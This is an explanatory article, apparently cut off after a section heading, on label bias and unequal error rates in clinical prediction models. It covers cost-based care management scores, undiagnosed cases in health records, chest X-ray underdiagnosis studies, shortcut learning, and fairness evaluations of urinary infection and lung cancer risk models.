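| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly by the usual standards, and a developer could defend any of them. But the Black share of the selected patients almost doubles from the first model to the last, reaching 26.7%. This rise is a better guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve, because the last model used only information available in advance.

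Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

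Some developers have only the cost label. They may still be able to reduce the harm by leaving out certain inputs, according to Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but one spent more last year because she lives near a clinic. Past spending helps to predict her future spending, but it says little about whether she is sicker. The paper proves that an input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. (The proof assumes that the input enters the model as a simple linear term.)

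The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost, but one used all the variables and the other left out past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. A cost model that includes race can learn that Black patients cost less. In the diabetes survey, by contrast, adding race improved the risk estimates because the label was sound.

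### If 30% of cases are never diagnosed

Most medical models predict diagnoses rather than cost. Diagnoses seem much closer to illness, but they leave out people whose illness no doctor has diagnosed. In England, about 30% of people with type 2 diabetes are undiagnosed, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

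Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. The group consists of 100 people with a 50% risk, 400 with a 10% risk and 500 with a 2% risk, so the three sets contain 50, 40 and 10 cases. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. A model trained on complete records predicts everyone's risk correctly, so the doctors miss only the 10 cases in the lowest-risk set.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 cases are never diagnosed, and that the developers fit the model to this group separately. The undiagnosed cases might be spread evenly, or they might be concentrated among people who don't look ill. For example, doctors might find all 50 cases in the highest set but only 16 of the 40 in the middle set and 4 of the 10 in the lowest.

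| | All cases diagnosed | 30% missing, evenly | 30% missing, none at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk where the truth is 50% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Estimated risk where the truth is 10% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Estimated risk where the truth is 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| People treated | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent miss rate (diagnosed cases only) | 10% | 50% | 29% |
| True miss rate (all cases) | 10% | 50% | 50% |

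In both faulty versions, the 400 people with a 10% risk fall below the cutoff, and the true miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. When the missing cases are concentrated, an auditor who uses the records calculates a miss rate of only 29%, because the records also leave out many of the people the model misses.

Even when the missing cases are spread evenly and the apparent miss rate is right, the auditor can easily misread it. In the records, the group has less disease (7% instead of 10%), a higher miss rate and perfect calibration. A correct score produces the same pattern in a group whose risk really is lower, so nobody could tell the two situations apart from the records alone. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the general point that when measurement is biased, a model that predicts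 the recorded data accurately will misestimate the truth, and an auditor can't detect the errors from those data without knowing how the bias works.

The correct model would fail the same audit. It predicts 100 cases where the records show 70, so it appears to overestimate the group's risk by more than 40%.

Removing group membership from the model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose a second group of 1,000 has the same true risks and complete records. A model that can't distinguish the groups learns the average of their recorded risks. If cases are missing evenly from the first group's records, the model gives the middle set a risk of 8.5%, just above the cutoff, and the harm disappears. If cases are missing mainly from the lower-risk sets, it gives the middle set a risk of 7%, and doctors stop treating that set in both groups. The true miss rate is then 50% even in the group with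 complete records.

### Groups that doctors test less

Under-diagnosis often begins with under-testing. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe how developers record untested patients as healthy because they have no positive result. If doctors test one group less, more of its sick members are mislabelled as healthy. Missing tests also affect a model's inputs. *Potential source of bias in AI models* notes that developers often fill in a normal value for a laboratory test that nobody ordered, and cites a review in which 49 of 107 risk tools built on health records made no allowance for missing data.

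Measuring the effect requires a test that everybody receives. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used blood tests from UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from all its volunteers when they joined, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. Among 186,449 volunteers, they looked for people whose blood results were in the range for a disease but whose medical records contained no sign of it.

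| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-range result but no record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of those, recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Cases lost by training on records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, all with the same inputs. They used each model to choose which 10% of the people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer cases than those trained on the blood results.

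For diabetes, training the model on records instead of blood results raised the share of undiagnosed cases it missed among non-white participants from 11% to 68%, but did not change the miss rate for white participants. The model trained on blood results missed fewer cases because it selected 74% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis. About 3% of those selected had a disease-range result, which is high enough to justify screening because the cutoff for diabetes screening is 1.5%.

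Not everybody with a disease-range result has the disease. Doctors need more than one reading for a diagnosis, and they may reasonably ignore a borderline value. Of 23 people who still had no diabetes record when the researchers measured them again, only 43% were still in the diabetes range. But the gap between the models grew when Jeong and colleagues counted only the more extreme results, which suggests that borderline values don't explain the gap.

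The study also tested what happens when researchers judge a model against a flawed label. It compared an anemia model trained on blood results with one trained on diagnoses made over the next five years. The second model's AUC was 0.06 higher when both were judged against later diagnoses, but 0.08 lower when both were judged against blood results. A hospital that chose between them using its diagnosis records would have picked the model that was worse at finding anemia.

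A developer can't correct labels by assuming that the minority group always has more missing cases. Doctors had already recorded anemia in 57% of the non-white participants who had it, compared with 36% of the white ones, and in 45% of the most deprived, compared with 34% of the least deprived. The severity of the anemia did not explain the differences in how quickly doctors recorded the remaining cases.

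### Estimating the missing cases

If nobody has tested everyone, researchers have to estimate how many cases are missing, and that requires assumptions.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues correct for unequal testing by using the stage at which doctors find the disease. If a disease gets steadily worse and doctors test one group less, they will find more of that group's cases late. The method uses the test results to estimate how many people are in an early, undetected stage, then predicts how many diagnoses there would have been if doctors had tested both groups equally often. In simulated data, the under-tested group had 1.34 actual cases for every one that a standard model predicted. With the corrected model, the ratio was 1.02.

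They then applied the method to kidney disease in British health records. People without diabetes were the under-tested group, since people with diabetes had about ten times their odds of having a urine test in any six months. The ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody knows how many of these patients had kidney disease. The case count presumably depends on the method's own estimates. The method also assumes that doctors find advanced disease equally often in both groups, which may not be true where people struggle to see a doctor.

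Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a related approach that uses a causal model of who gets tested to fill in results for untested patients. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, take the expected rate of the disease in each group from outside studies. Among patients at UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, 5.8% of African Americans and 4.3% of non-Hispanic White patients had a diagnosis, but the expected rates were 18.6% and 10%. The researchers treated patients without a diagnosis as unknown instead of healthy, and labeled the likeliest of them as cases until each group reached its expected rate. Their model missed 19% to 23% of cases, depending on the group, while standard models missed 47% to 61%.

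The true cases in that comparison were patients whose records showed an Alzheimer's diagnosis or other signs of the disease, such as certain prescriptions, which also depend on seeing a doctor. As a more independent check, the researchers looked at patients' genetic risk. Among White, Hispanic and East Asian patients, it was clearly higher in those the model flagged than in those it cleared. The researchers don't report the same for African Americans, the group with the highest expected rate.

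Direct measurement needs fewer assumptions and doesn't have to cover everyone. Jeong and colleagues trained a model on blood results from a random 10% of their training participants. For diabetes and kidney disease, it did as well as a correction that adjusted the recorded diagnoses, and for anemia it did better.

### Is cost a legitimate target?

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, because care management is partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most. Costs are also well measured and easy to get from insurance claims, while health has no single agreed measure. The Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies use similar tools. For an insurer setting its budget, cost is the right label, and the scores' calibration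 for cost would be a good reason to trust them.

Predicting total cost was a problem because the hospital used the score to decide who needed help. The evidence on care management also weakens the financial argument for predicting total cost. These programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and home care. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore look for avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%), and it selected 50% more Black patients.

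A harder objection is that records of illness depend on access to care too. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from diagnoses in the hospital's records. The true gap in illness was larger than 26% if doctors under-diagnosed Black patients, and smaller if they diagnosed Black patients more readily, as British doctors did with anemia. Readier diagnosis is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the blood tests and blood pressure readings all showed Black patients to be sicker too. But the hospital had those results only for patients whose doctors had measured them.

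*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate labels and tests it on the same three targets of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. The method needs only a small sample, here 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data. It can help a developer choose the least biased of the available labels, but it would have trouble with an error that all of them share, such as illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

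The hospital ultimately wants to know how much each patient would gain from the programme, and neither cost nor illness measures this. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume the neediest patients will benefit most. But a nurse's phone calls may not help some very sick patients, while a moderately ill patient who keeps missing appointments might gain a lot. To measure the gain, a hospital would have to offer places at random to some eligible patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

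## Chest X-ray models: missed disease and the dispute over its cause

Developers of chest X-ray models, like those of the care management algorithm, rely on records. They usually take their labels from reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care. Since 2021, researchers have found that these models miss more disease in some groups than in others, but they disagree about whether the cause is a defect in the models, errors in the reports or real differences between the patients.

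### A score for "no finding"

An X-ray model is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the brightness of each pixel in an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about 14 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Developers train it by adjusting the numbers until its scores fit the labels on a set of images. Many models also score a label called "no finding," meaning the X-ray report confirms none of the listed problems.

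A high score on the "no finding" label suggests health, so the usual meanings of the error terms are reversed. A false positive is a missed disease, where the model classifies a sick patient as healthy, and a false negative is a false alarm, where it classifies a healthy patient as sick.

Hospitals can use such scores for triage, to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which AI triage cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. A sick patient misclassified as healthy would go to the back of the queue.

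### The 2021 study

The debate began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR has 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, CheXpert has 223,648 from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team also trained a model on all three together. The models received only the images, not the patients' age, sex or race.

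The researchers used one cutoff for all patients in each collection. In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and some of the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

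In the Stanford data, the models also missed disease more often in women and younger adults. But in the NIH data, they missed it more often in men and in people over 80. Few patients in the NIH test set were over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its doctors are studying.

In most of the data, the groups with more misses had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that a model that was merely worse at reading one group's X-rays would make more errors of both kinds, and concluded that the models were selectively calling patients in under-served groups healthy.

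### Age, base rates and one cutoff

Two teams published criticisms in the same journal the next year. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, objected, as their title indicates, that other differences between the groups could be responsible. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointed out that the groups differ in age, in which diseases they have and in the proportion who are healthy. In the Stanford data, 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding. Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%.

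An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence in an X-ray can be summarized as a score that averages 2 in healthy people and 0 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The image also shows roughly how old the patient is, and 7% of the older patients and 21% of the younger ones are healthy. A well-trained model combines the score with the patient's age to give every patient the correct probability of being healthy, and it clears everyone with a probability above 30%.

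| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are healthy | 7% | 21% |
| Miss rate | 3% | 11% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 22% |
| Share of cleared patients who are sick | 43% | 34% |

This model's labels are correct, it is calibrated, and its AUC is 0.92 in both groups. Yet it misses disease more than three times as often in younger patients and raises half as many false alarms among them, because the single cutoff falls at a different point on the same ROC curve for each group. A model with no defect can therefore produce more misses and fewer false alarms in one group, so this pattern alone can't establish selective underdiagnosis.

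The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, with cleared patients less likely to be sick in the younger group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their data and also attribute it to differences in base rates. Women and younger people had higher miss rates, but when the model called them healthy, it was right more often than for men and older people.

Base rates explain the age gap in missed disease better than the racial gap. Among Stanford women in the same age band, the share with no finding differs between races by at most 7 percentage points, and by only 2 among the older women. The racial gap was found in the Boston data, where the mix of ages and diseases may differ more between races.

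### Labels taken from reports

Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels. Reading hundreds of thousands of X-rays again for a research project is impractical, so software extracts the labels from the original reports. The CheXpert software marks each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted everything except "positive" as negative, so an X-ray whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia was labeled "no finding". When radiologists checked some of the software's labels, its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software recognizes most of the healthy patients and is usually right when it labels a patient healthy.

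Another objection is that any errors in the radiologists' reports affect the test labels as well as the training labels, because the researchers split each collection at random. As with undiagnosed cases in health records, a model that missed the same disease as the radiologists would show no gap between groups, while a model that found it would appear to raise false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the miss rates are evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are accurate. In that case the training labels are accurate too, and the models can't have learned their bias from them.

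This argument rules out only one way a model could become defective. Even with accurate labels, a model could still read X-rays poorly for a group that was rare in its training data. It is also hard to blame the result on overlooked disease alone, because a good model tested on records that missed disease in under-served groups would show extra false alarms in those groups, and the 2021 study found fewer false alarms there.

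Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause, not that the models are fair. Developers can reweight the training data or adjust the cutoffs if the groups differ in age or base rate, but experts have to relabel the images if radiologists mislabeled one group.

### The case for equal miss rates

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated several of these objections in the original paper. They agree that labels from clinical records may contain doctors' biases, but they regard this as a reason for more concern, because a model could miss the patients whom doctors missed and also others whom doctors had caught. They call this bias amplification.

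They argue that equal miss rates are desirable even when a disease is rarer in one group, because a group whose illness goes undetected more often is at a disadvantage, whatever the statistical reason. They want regulators to check miss rates by group before approving such models, particularly for triage.

But they are skeptical of group-specific cutoffs. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three kinds of insurance already make 180 groups, many of them too small for a reliable cutoff. People also describe their own race inconsistently. And equalizing both error rates can mean deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

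A stricter cutoff for everybody might meet much of their concern. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1 score, which here is

F1 = 2 × (healthy patients cleared) / (all patients cleared + all healthy patients)

Clearing one more patient, whose chance of being healthy is p, adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. The F1 score therefore rises whenever p is more than half its current value, so the best cutoff on a calibrated score is half the highest achievable F1. That cutoff is never above 50%, because F1 can't exceed 1, and it is 30% when the highest F1 is 0.6. With a cutoff below 50%, a model can clear patients who are more likely to be sick than healthy.

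No hospital would choose such a cutoff if it weighed the harm of a delayed pneumonia against the harm of reading a healthy person's X-ray too early. In the invented example, a cutoff of 90% lowers the miss rates to about 0.03% in the older group and 0.3% in the younger. But the model then clears only 8% of the healthy older patients and 22% of the healthy younger ones, so it does much less to shorten the queue. The gap in the 2021 study therefore arises partly from a cutoff suited to comparing models rather than treating patients.

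### Matching the patients

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. Using the Stanford and Boston collections, they set a single cutoff that gave a 20% false alarm rate across all patients and compared error rates by race and sex. They then drew new test sets in which the groups were more alike in age and in how common each disease was.

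Matching the groups removed part of the gaps, so that part reflected who was in each group, not how well the model read their X-rays. The rest could come from a defect in the model, errors in the reports, or a difference between the patients that the researchers did not match for.

Pfohl and colleagues offer a more general way to decide what to match. They ask what gap would appear if the model were as good as the data allow, which depends on how the groups differ.

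| How the groups differ | Example | When a good model's gap should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: one group has more high-risk features, but a feature means the same risk in both | One group is older | Comparing patients with the same features |
| Base rate: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same | An infection is spreading in one town | Comparing sick with sick and well with well, if the model can't tell the groups apart |
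| Outcome: the same features mean different risks | Diabetes at a BMI of 25 in Asian and White Americans | Comparing patients with the same score, if the model accounts for the group |
| Presentation: the disease is equally common but looks different | A heart attack that raises troponin less in women | Comparing patients with the same score, if the model accounts for the group |

In each of these cases, the best possible model can have different average error rates in the two groups. The condition in the base rate row matters for X-rays because the images often reveal the group. In the invented example, disease looked the same at every age and only the base rate differed. The error rates would have been equal if the model could not infer age, but it could do so from the images and used that information. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs identify the group almost perfectly, a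 good model behaves as though each patient's group were one of its inputs.

### Reweighting the comparison

Glocker and colleagues discarded patients when they drew new test sets, whereas Pfohl and colleagues keep everyone. To examine one group, they weight each patient in the whole population by the probability that a person with the same features belongs to that group. The weighted population then has the same mix of features as the group, and they compare the model's performance in the group and in the weighted population.

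Suppose a model misses 12% of sick patients under 40 and 4% of older ones. Group A has 75 younger and 25 older sick patients, so the model misses 10% of them. Group B has 25 younger and 75 older, so it misses 6%. To match group A's age mix, each patient in the combined population gets a weight equal to the share of their age group that belongs to A, which is 0.75 for younger patients and 0.25 for older ones. The weighted miss rate is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 4%, or 10%, the same as in group A, so age accounts for the whole gap between the groups. If the model had missed 13% of group A's patients with the same age mix, some of the gap would have remained after the weighting.

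Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data with two prediction tasks. The inputs explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They generally did not explain the differences in predicting who had public health insurance, and adding each person's race to the inputs improved those predictions for nearly every group.

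The method can make a bad model look acceptable. In the example, the 12% miss rate in younger patients might be unavoidable, or the developers might have trained the model on too few young people. The weighting gives the same result in both cases, because it shows only that the gap is associated with age. Comparing patients with the same score has a similar weakness, since a crude score can pass that test and still work poorly for one group. Developers therefore need other evidence that the model is good, such as a comparison with a model trained on more data from the group.

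Biased samples are a harder problem. If hospitals X-ray people in one group only when they are very ill, even the best model for the resulting data will misjudge members of that group outside the sample, and no weighting within the sample will reveal the error. The Boston collection has a limitation of this kind. The hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients who entered intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack this information, and the 2021 study measured racial gaps among unusually sick people.

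### Can a model use race or sex as a shortcut?

A computer model can identify a patient's age group and race from a chest X-ray better than radiologists can. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a vision-language model trained by matching X-rays with the text of their reports instead of with disease labels. They kept the model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' characteristics from its internal representation of 480 X-rays. The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognizing patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognizing Black patients. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

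*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that general-purpose models may hold more information about patients' sex and race than narrower ones. Across 127,118 X-rays, the internal representations of a large pretrained X-ray model differed more between men and women, and between patients of different races, than those of a model trained on the Stanford data.

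A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) cites work on covid-19 detectors that may have relied on markers printed on the X-rays. A model that linked sex or race with a disease in the same way would tend to miss the disease in the group where it was rarer in the training data.

But a model can contain information about race without using it for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues found that training a classifier on a model's internal representation, as Yang and colleagues did, is not enough to show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes a stronger test, which involves measuring how strongly a model represents a characteristic such as race and checking whether the gaps between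 groups grow as that representation gets stronger. The paper reports cases in which shortcuts were not responsible for the gaps.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers created the conditions for a shortcut. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025), Knopp, Bender and colleagues trained models to detect narrowed leg arteries from photoacoustic images of the calf. A scanner makes these images by shining light into tissue and recording the resulting sound. Every training set had equal numbers of men and women, and of sick and healthy people. The researchers changed only how many of the sick people were men.

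When half of the sick people in the training data were men, the models performed about equally well whatever the mix in the test set. When all of them were men, the AUC fell by 0.21 on a test set in which the sexes had equal disease rates. The gap in missed disease between women and men also generally grew as the training data became more lopsided. The study included only 147 people, with 48 in each training set, and few real datasets are so extreme. But because only the mix of patients changed, the experiment shows that an uneven mix can cause the problem.

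X-ray models use such shortcuts to some extent, according to an earlier study led by Yang, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). It covered X-rays from six collections, as well as images of eyes and skin. The disease models contained substantial information about age, race and sex, and their reliance on it was associated with unequal error rates.

Using a patient's age isn't always a mistake, though. In the invented example, the model needed the patient's age to give correct probabilities, and a radiologist would also consider it. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the link between the group and the disease holds at the hospital using the model. If one hospital treats mostly young people with asthma and another treats many young people with tuberculosis, a model trained at the first will learn a link between youth and healthy lungs that doesn't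 hold at the second.

### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

The 2024 study also tested whether corrections carry over to new hospitals. Developers can train a model to rely less on demographic information or to have more equal error rates across groups. These corrections worked on data from the original hospitals, but the models with the smallest gaps in error rates there often did not have the smallest gaps elsewhere. The models that contained the least demographic information tended to have the smallest gaps at new hospitals.

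Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2025 when they compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on labeled images. On the Boston test data, the two models had almost the same AUC for "no finding," but CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups. On four datasets from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps.

Some remedies are simple. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that artificially varying the training images makes models fairer and less able to detect race. Yang and colleagues mentioned the patient's group in the text that accompanies the image, for example asking about pneumonia in "this female patient." This narrowed the gaps for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lungs, but not for pneumonia.

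A correction designed for one mix of ages, scanners and diseases may not suit a new hospital with a different mix. The safest course is for each hospital to measure the error rates on its own patients, preferably with labels its own experts have checked.

### Groups that nobody thought to check

Comparing men with women, or one race with another, can miss larger problems. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on about 180,000 Stanford X-rays and tested it on 22,281 others. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model missed 53% of the enlarged hearts (a sensitivity of 47%).

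The researchers first divided the test patients in the usual ways, by sex, age, race, weight, other illnesses and type of X-ray. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across these groups. It was highest for Black patients, who also had a higher false alarm rate (11%, against 6% overall). The 2021 study, which used different data and looked at "no finding" instead of one disease, found the opposite pattern for Black patients.

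They then used an algorithm to group the images into 15 clusters, based on the heart model's scores and features from a general image model that had not been trained on medical pictures. Sensitivity in these clusters ranged from 10% to 98%. The lowest figure came from a cluster with many heavy men, in which the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts. The highest came from a cluster in which the model flagged almost everyone, including 98% of the people with normal hearts.

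Part of this range comes from the method. The algorithm used the model's own scores to form the clusters, so it could group people with similar scores together. A cluster of people whose scores are mostly above the cutoff will have a high sensitivity and a high false alarm rate even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The extremes are therefore not good evidence of differences between kinds of people, and the clusters are more useful for choosing which groups to investigate.

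The images in some clusters shared a recognizable feature. The direction of the X-ray beam was the strongest of these. Radiographers usually send the beam from back to front through a standing patient. If the patient can't stand, they send it from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The model caught 59% of enlarged hearts in back-to-front images and 46% in front-to-back images. Another cluster contained many people with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised the average of its accuracies on sick and healthy patients with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

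Several clusters did not correspond to anything in the records. Two had similar profiles but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals send patients in poorly served clusters to a specialist, even if nobody knows what those patients have in common.

### Radiologists as a yardstick

Whether a model with unequal error rates is an improvement depends partly on how unequal doctors' error rates are. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model detected three problems, including fluid around the lungs, at least as well as the radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its miss rates differed more than theirs between women and men, old and young, and Black and white patients.

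This evidence is weaker than its p-values make it appear. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, meaning that chance could almost never produce such a difference. Values that small are impossible to get from 666 images and three readers, and they almost certainly come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same images, which makes small differences look certain. Averaging the three radiologists also evens out some of their random errors, while the model is a single reader. The reference diagnoses came from other radiologists, so mistakes that radiologists share would not count as errors.

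Some of the model's widest gaps were also measured on few patients. In a Spanish X-ray collection, its miss rates for 45 of 48 findings differed by more than 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The difference was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, but only 163 X-rays showed one, and one of the age groups may have had just a handful of them.

### Doctors and a model diagnosing urinary infections

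Urinary infections allow a better comparison because a laboratory can grow bacteria from a urine sample (a culture), and the result doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion. The culture takes too long for an emergency visit, so doctors have to decide without it. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 149,449 visits to nine American emergency departments and trained a model to predict the culture result from the quick urine tests that doctors already had. They counted a patient as infected if the culture was positive and the doctor's notes mentioned at least one symptom.

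| | Doctors | Model, 28% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 36.6% | 32% |
| False alarm rate | 9.1% | 7.8% |

The researchers divided the patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, which gave 19 groups of at least 2,000 visits. The model had lower rates of missed infections and false alarms than the doctors in every group. The lower miss rates were guaranteed, because the researchers had lowered the cutoff one point at a time until the model missed fewer infections than the doctors in each group. The more informative result is that the model also raised fewer false alarms at that cutoff.

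The comparison favors the model in some ways. Software searched the notes for symptoms, and those symptoms both helped to define who was infected and served as inputs to the model. When Iscoe and colleagues dropped the symptom requirement from the definition, the model still made fewer errors of both kinds than the doctors in every group, but its advantage in false alarms shrank. They also had to infer some of the doctors' diagnoses from antibiotic prescriptions, so a doctor who sensibly waited for the culture before treating would count as having missed the infection.

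Doctors' error rates varied widely between groups. Doctors and the model both raised the most false alarms and missed the fewest infections among non-Hispanic White patients aged 85 or older. Both raised the fewest false alarms among men aged 18 to 44. Infections were more common in older patients (21% of visits by people aged 85 or older, against 12% at ages 18 to 44) and in women (15%, against 9% in men). So the groups with more disease tended to have fewer misses and more false alarms, as Reich's analysis predicts for a sound score with one cutoff. Older people also carry harmless bacteria in their urine more often, which can mislead both doctors and tests.

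Whether the model performed more evenly across the 19 groups than the doctors did depends on the measure. Its accuracy varied about half as much as theirs. But its diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one measure of how well a diagnosis separates sick people from well ones, varied more than theirs. The margins of error were too wide for either difference to be reliable.

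## Lung cancer risk models: when the score ranks some groups less well

If a troponin test gives unequal error rates, a hospital can change the cutoff for one group. Changing the cutoff helps much less when the score separates sick people from well people less clearly in one group. As with the invented blood test that gave noisier readings, lowering that group's cutoff catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

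Lung cancer screening programmes offer heavy smokers regular low-dose CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-rays of the chest. Many scans show nodules, small spots that are usually harmless, and a risk score helps doctors decide whom to scan again soon. Under one international protocol, people with a risk of 6% or more have another scan in three months instead of a year or two.

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. Sybil is a neural network that uses the whole scan. Venkadesh21, called the nodule model below, is a neural network that uses only a small block of tissue around each nodule, after people have marked the nodules. PanCan2b is an older formula that combines age, sex, family history, emphysema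 (lung damage common in smokers) and the nodules' appearance.

The test set had 5,911 scans from 3,492 people, including 581 scans from people with lung cancer. The researchers gave each model a single cutoff that produced a 10% false alarm rate over all participants. The table shows the results for the two neural networks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Nodule model: AUC | Nodule model: sensitivity | Sybil: AUC | Sybil: sensitivity |
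|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 71% (65–76) | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 66% (60–71) |
| Men | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 66% (61–71) | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 53% (48–58) |
| White | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 69% (65–73) | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) | 59% (55–63) |
| Black | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 39% (23–59) | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 43% (24–63) |
| Over 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 70% (65–75) | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) | 61% (56–66) |
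| 61 or younger | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 65% (58–71) | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 53% (47–60) |
| Finished high school | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 68% (64–72) | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) | 59% (55–63) |
| Did not finish | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 68% (54–82) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 56% (41–71) |

### Weaker ranking or shifted scores

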